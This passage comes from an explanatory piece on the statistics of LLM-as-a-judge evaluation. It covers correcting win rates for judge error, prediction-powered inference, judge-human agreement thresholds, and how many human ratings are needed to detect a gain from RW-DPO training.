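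Researchers can estimate $t$ and $f$ by having people rate some of the same comparisons. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these ratings to correct the estimated win rate and to construct a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the judged test data and the human ratings. The human ratings often contribute more of the uncertainty. Suppose $t=0.80$, $f=0.30$, the test has 2,000 prompts, and people rate 200 of the comparisons, half of them as wins. The corrected win rate has a standard error of about 6.5 points, compared with 1.1 for the uncorrected one. Reducing the human ratings' contribution to 1 point would take about 7,400 ratings. Researchers would also need to estimate the error rates separately for each method and each test, since a length bias helps only the method with longer responses.

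Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends, avoids estimating the two error rates. It takes the judge's average verdict on all prompts and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a subset that people also rated. It can also give the judge less weight if its verdicts predict the human ones poorly. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. If human and judge verdicts each split about evenly, these thresholds correspond to agreement of about 82% and 72%. A judge with 75% agreement has a squared correlation of 0.25, so even with unlimited judged prompts, it reduces the human ratings needed to detect a 2-point lead only from 4,900 to about 3,700.

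The correction is still needed when the judge's agreement with people is high. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and for many numerical measures of agreement the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real judge had "substantial agreement" with people, but statistical tests on its raw scores would have led to a false finding.

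### Preference accuracy and human ratings

Preference accuracy is well suited to calculating a robustness gain because it needs no judge, and in a simulated shift researchers can relabel the test pairs with the new rule. But its reliability depends on the quality of the labels. In the RW-DPO experiment, accuracy measures agreement with GPT-4's ratings of other models' responses, which may also have a length bias. Neither a fall in accuracy nor a rise in win rate is enough by itself to show that the responses got better or worse.

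Human ratings measure the win rate directly if the raters come from the population of interest. Disagreement among those raters is part of the win rate, so the sample-size formula applies without the adjustment for judge error. Raters from only one population would have the same limitation as a fixed judge, so detecting a robustness gain requires ratings from both old and new users.

Detecting a 2-point gain this way would take many more ratings than checking the RW-DPO result. If people preferred RW-DPO's responses over those of clean-label DPO 55% of the time, about 800 ratings, each on a different prompt, would have an 80% chance of detecting the lead. Repeating the comparison on pairs of responses with similar lengths would show how much of the lead depends on length. Ratings of a single pair of models would not capture the variation between training runs, so the 800 prompts should be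 divided among models trained with several seeds.
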